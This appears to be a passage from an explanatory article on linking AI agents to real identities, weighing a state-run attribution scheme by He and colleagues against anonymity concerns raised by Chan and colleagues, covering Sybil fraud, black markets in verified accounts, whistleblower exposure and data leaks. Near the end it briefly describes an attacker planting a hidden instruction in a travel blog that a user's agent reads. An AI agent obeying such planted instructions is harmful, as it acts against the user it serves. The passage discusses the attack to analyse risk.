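The airline has no name to sell or leak, and a thief who broke into either government database would get only half of the link. But both bodies belong to the same state, and He and colleagues acknowledge that nothing technical stops an authority that can compel both from joining the two halves. They also acknowledge that the system doesn't notify Alice and that no auditor can currently combine the two logs to review a complete trace. The center can also link all her agents to one number and, at the formal request of an authorised agency, cut them all off. Because each agent uses the same public identifier everywhere, the airline and the hotel can still match their records about it.

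A cryptographic alternative would require, say, three of five bodies to cooperate before anyone could recover a name. He et al. concede that this would resist abuse better, but object that it is hard to run at national scale and that the state would appoint the five bodies. Whether the second objection holds depends on the country, because a government could give some of the keys to bodies it doesn't control.

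They argue that a state should hold identities in this way only if companies threaten users more than the state does and the courts can restrain the authorities. They advise against deploying such a system where the courts can't restrain the authorities. They decline to judge whether China meets these conditions, although the case for their own system depends on it.

### Fraud, redress and the risks of being identified

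The main argument against anonymous agents is that one person can pretend to be many, which is known as a Sybil attack. Chan and colleagues cite somebody who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating songs and creating fake accounts to stream them. Anonymous agents would make similar schemes cheaper to run. Also, according to He and colleagues, a victim can observe everything an anonymous agent does and still have nobody to sue. The agent's bad reputation may warn future customers, but it doesn't compensate the victim.

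Identification catches fewer fraudsters than this suggests. He and colleagues note that every real-name system has produced a black market in verified accounts, and they expect theirs to do the same. Somebody who has passed the face check once can register any number of agents, so a fraudster could pay a stranger to register them, and a lawful trace would lead to the stranger.

Attribution can also harm honest users. Chan and colleagues warn that losing anonymity can help harassers find their targets, and that even the threat of losing it can discourage whistleblowers and people with unusual ideas. If Carla asked her employer's travel agent to report falsified safety records to a regulator, the employer's identity provider might issue the token and log the regulator's address. An outside intermediary wouldn't protect her, because her employer already knows who she is. She would need an agent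 and an identity provider unconnected to her job.

Leaks create further risks. Chan and colleagues observed in 2024 that whoever obtains a user's identity from an agent's ID may pass it on, deliberately or not. In a later paper, they add that leaked activity logs could help attackers choose valuable targets. An attacker who knew which travel blogs Alice's agent read could plant a hidden instruction in one of them.

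Chan and colleagues conclude that linking agents to identities won't be appropriate for every use. For the Lisbon trip, the agent could search for fares anonymously, hold seats under a number unique to Alice at that airline, and give her name only to buy the ticket. Setting a rule is harder for agents that send messages. The regulator would want to block 10,000 false reports from one fraudster without scaring off Carla. Giving each person a number would let the regulator limit how many reports the fraudster could send, but punishing the fraudster would require someone to be able to recover names, including Carla's.
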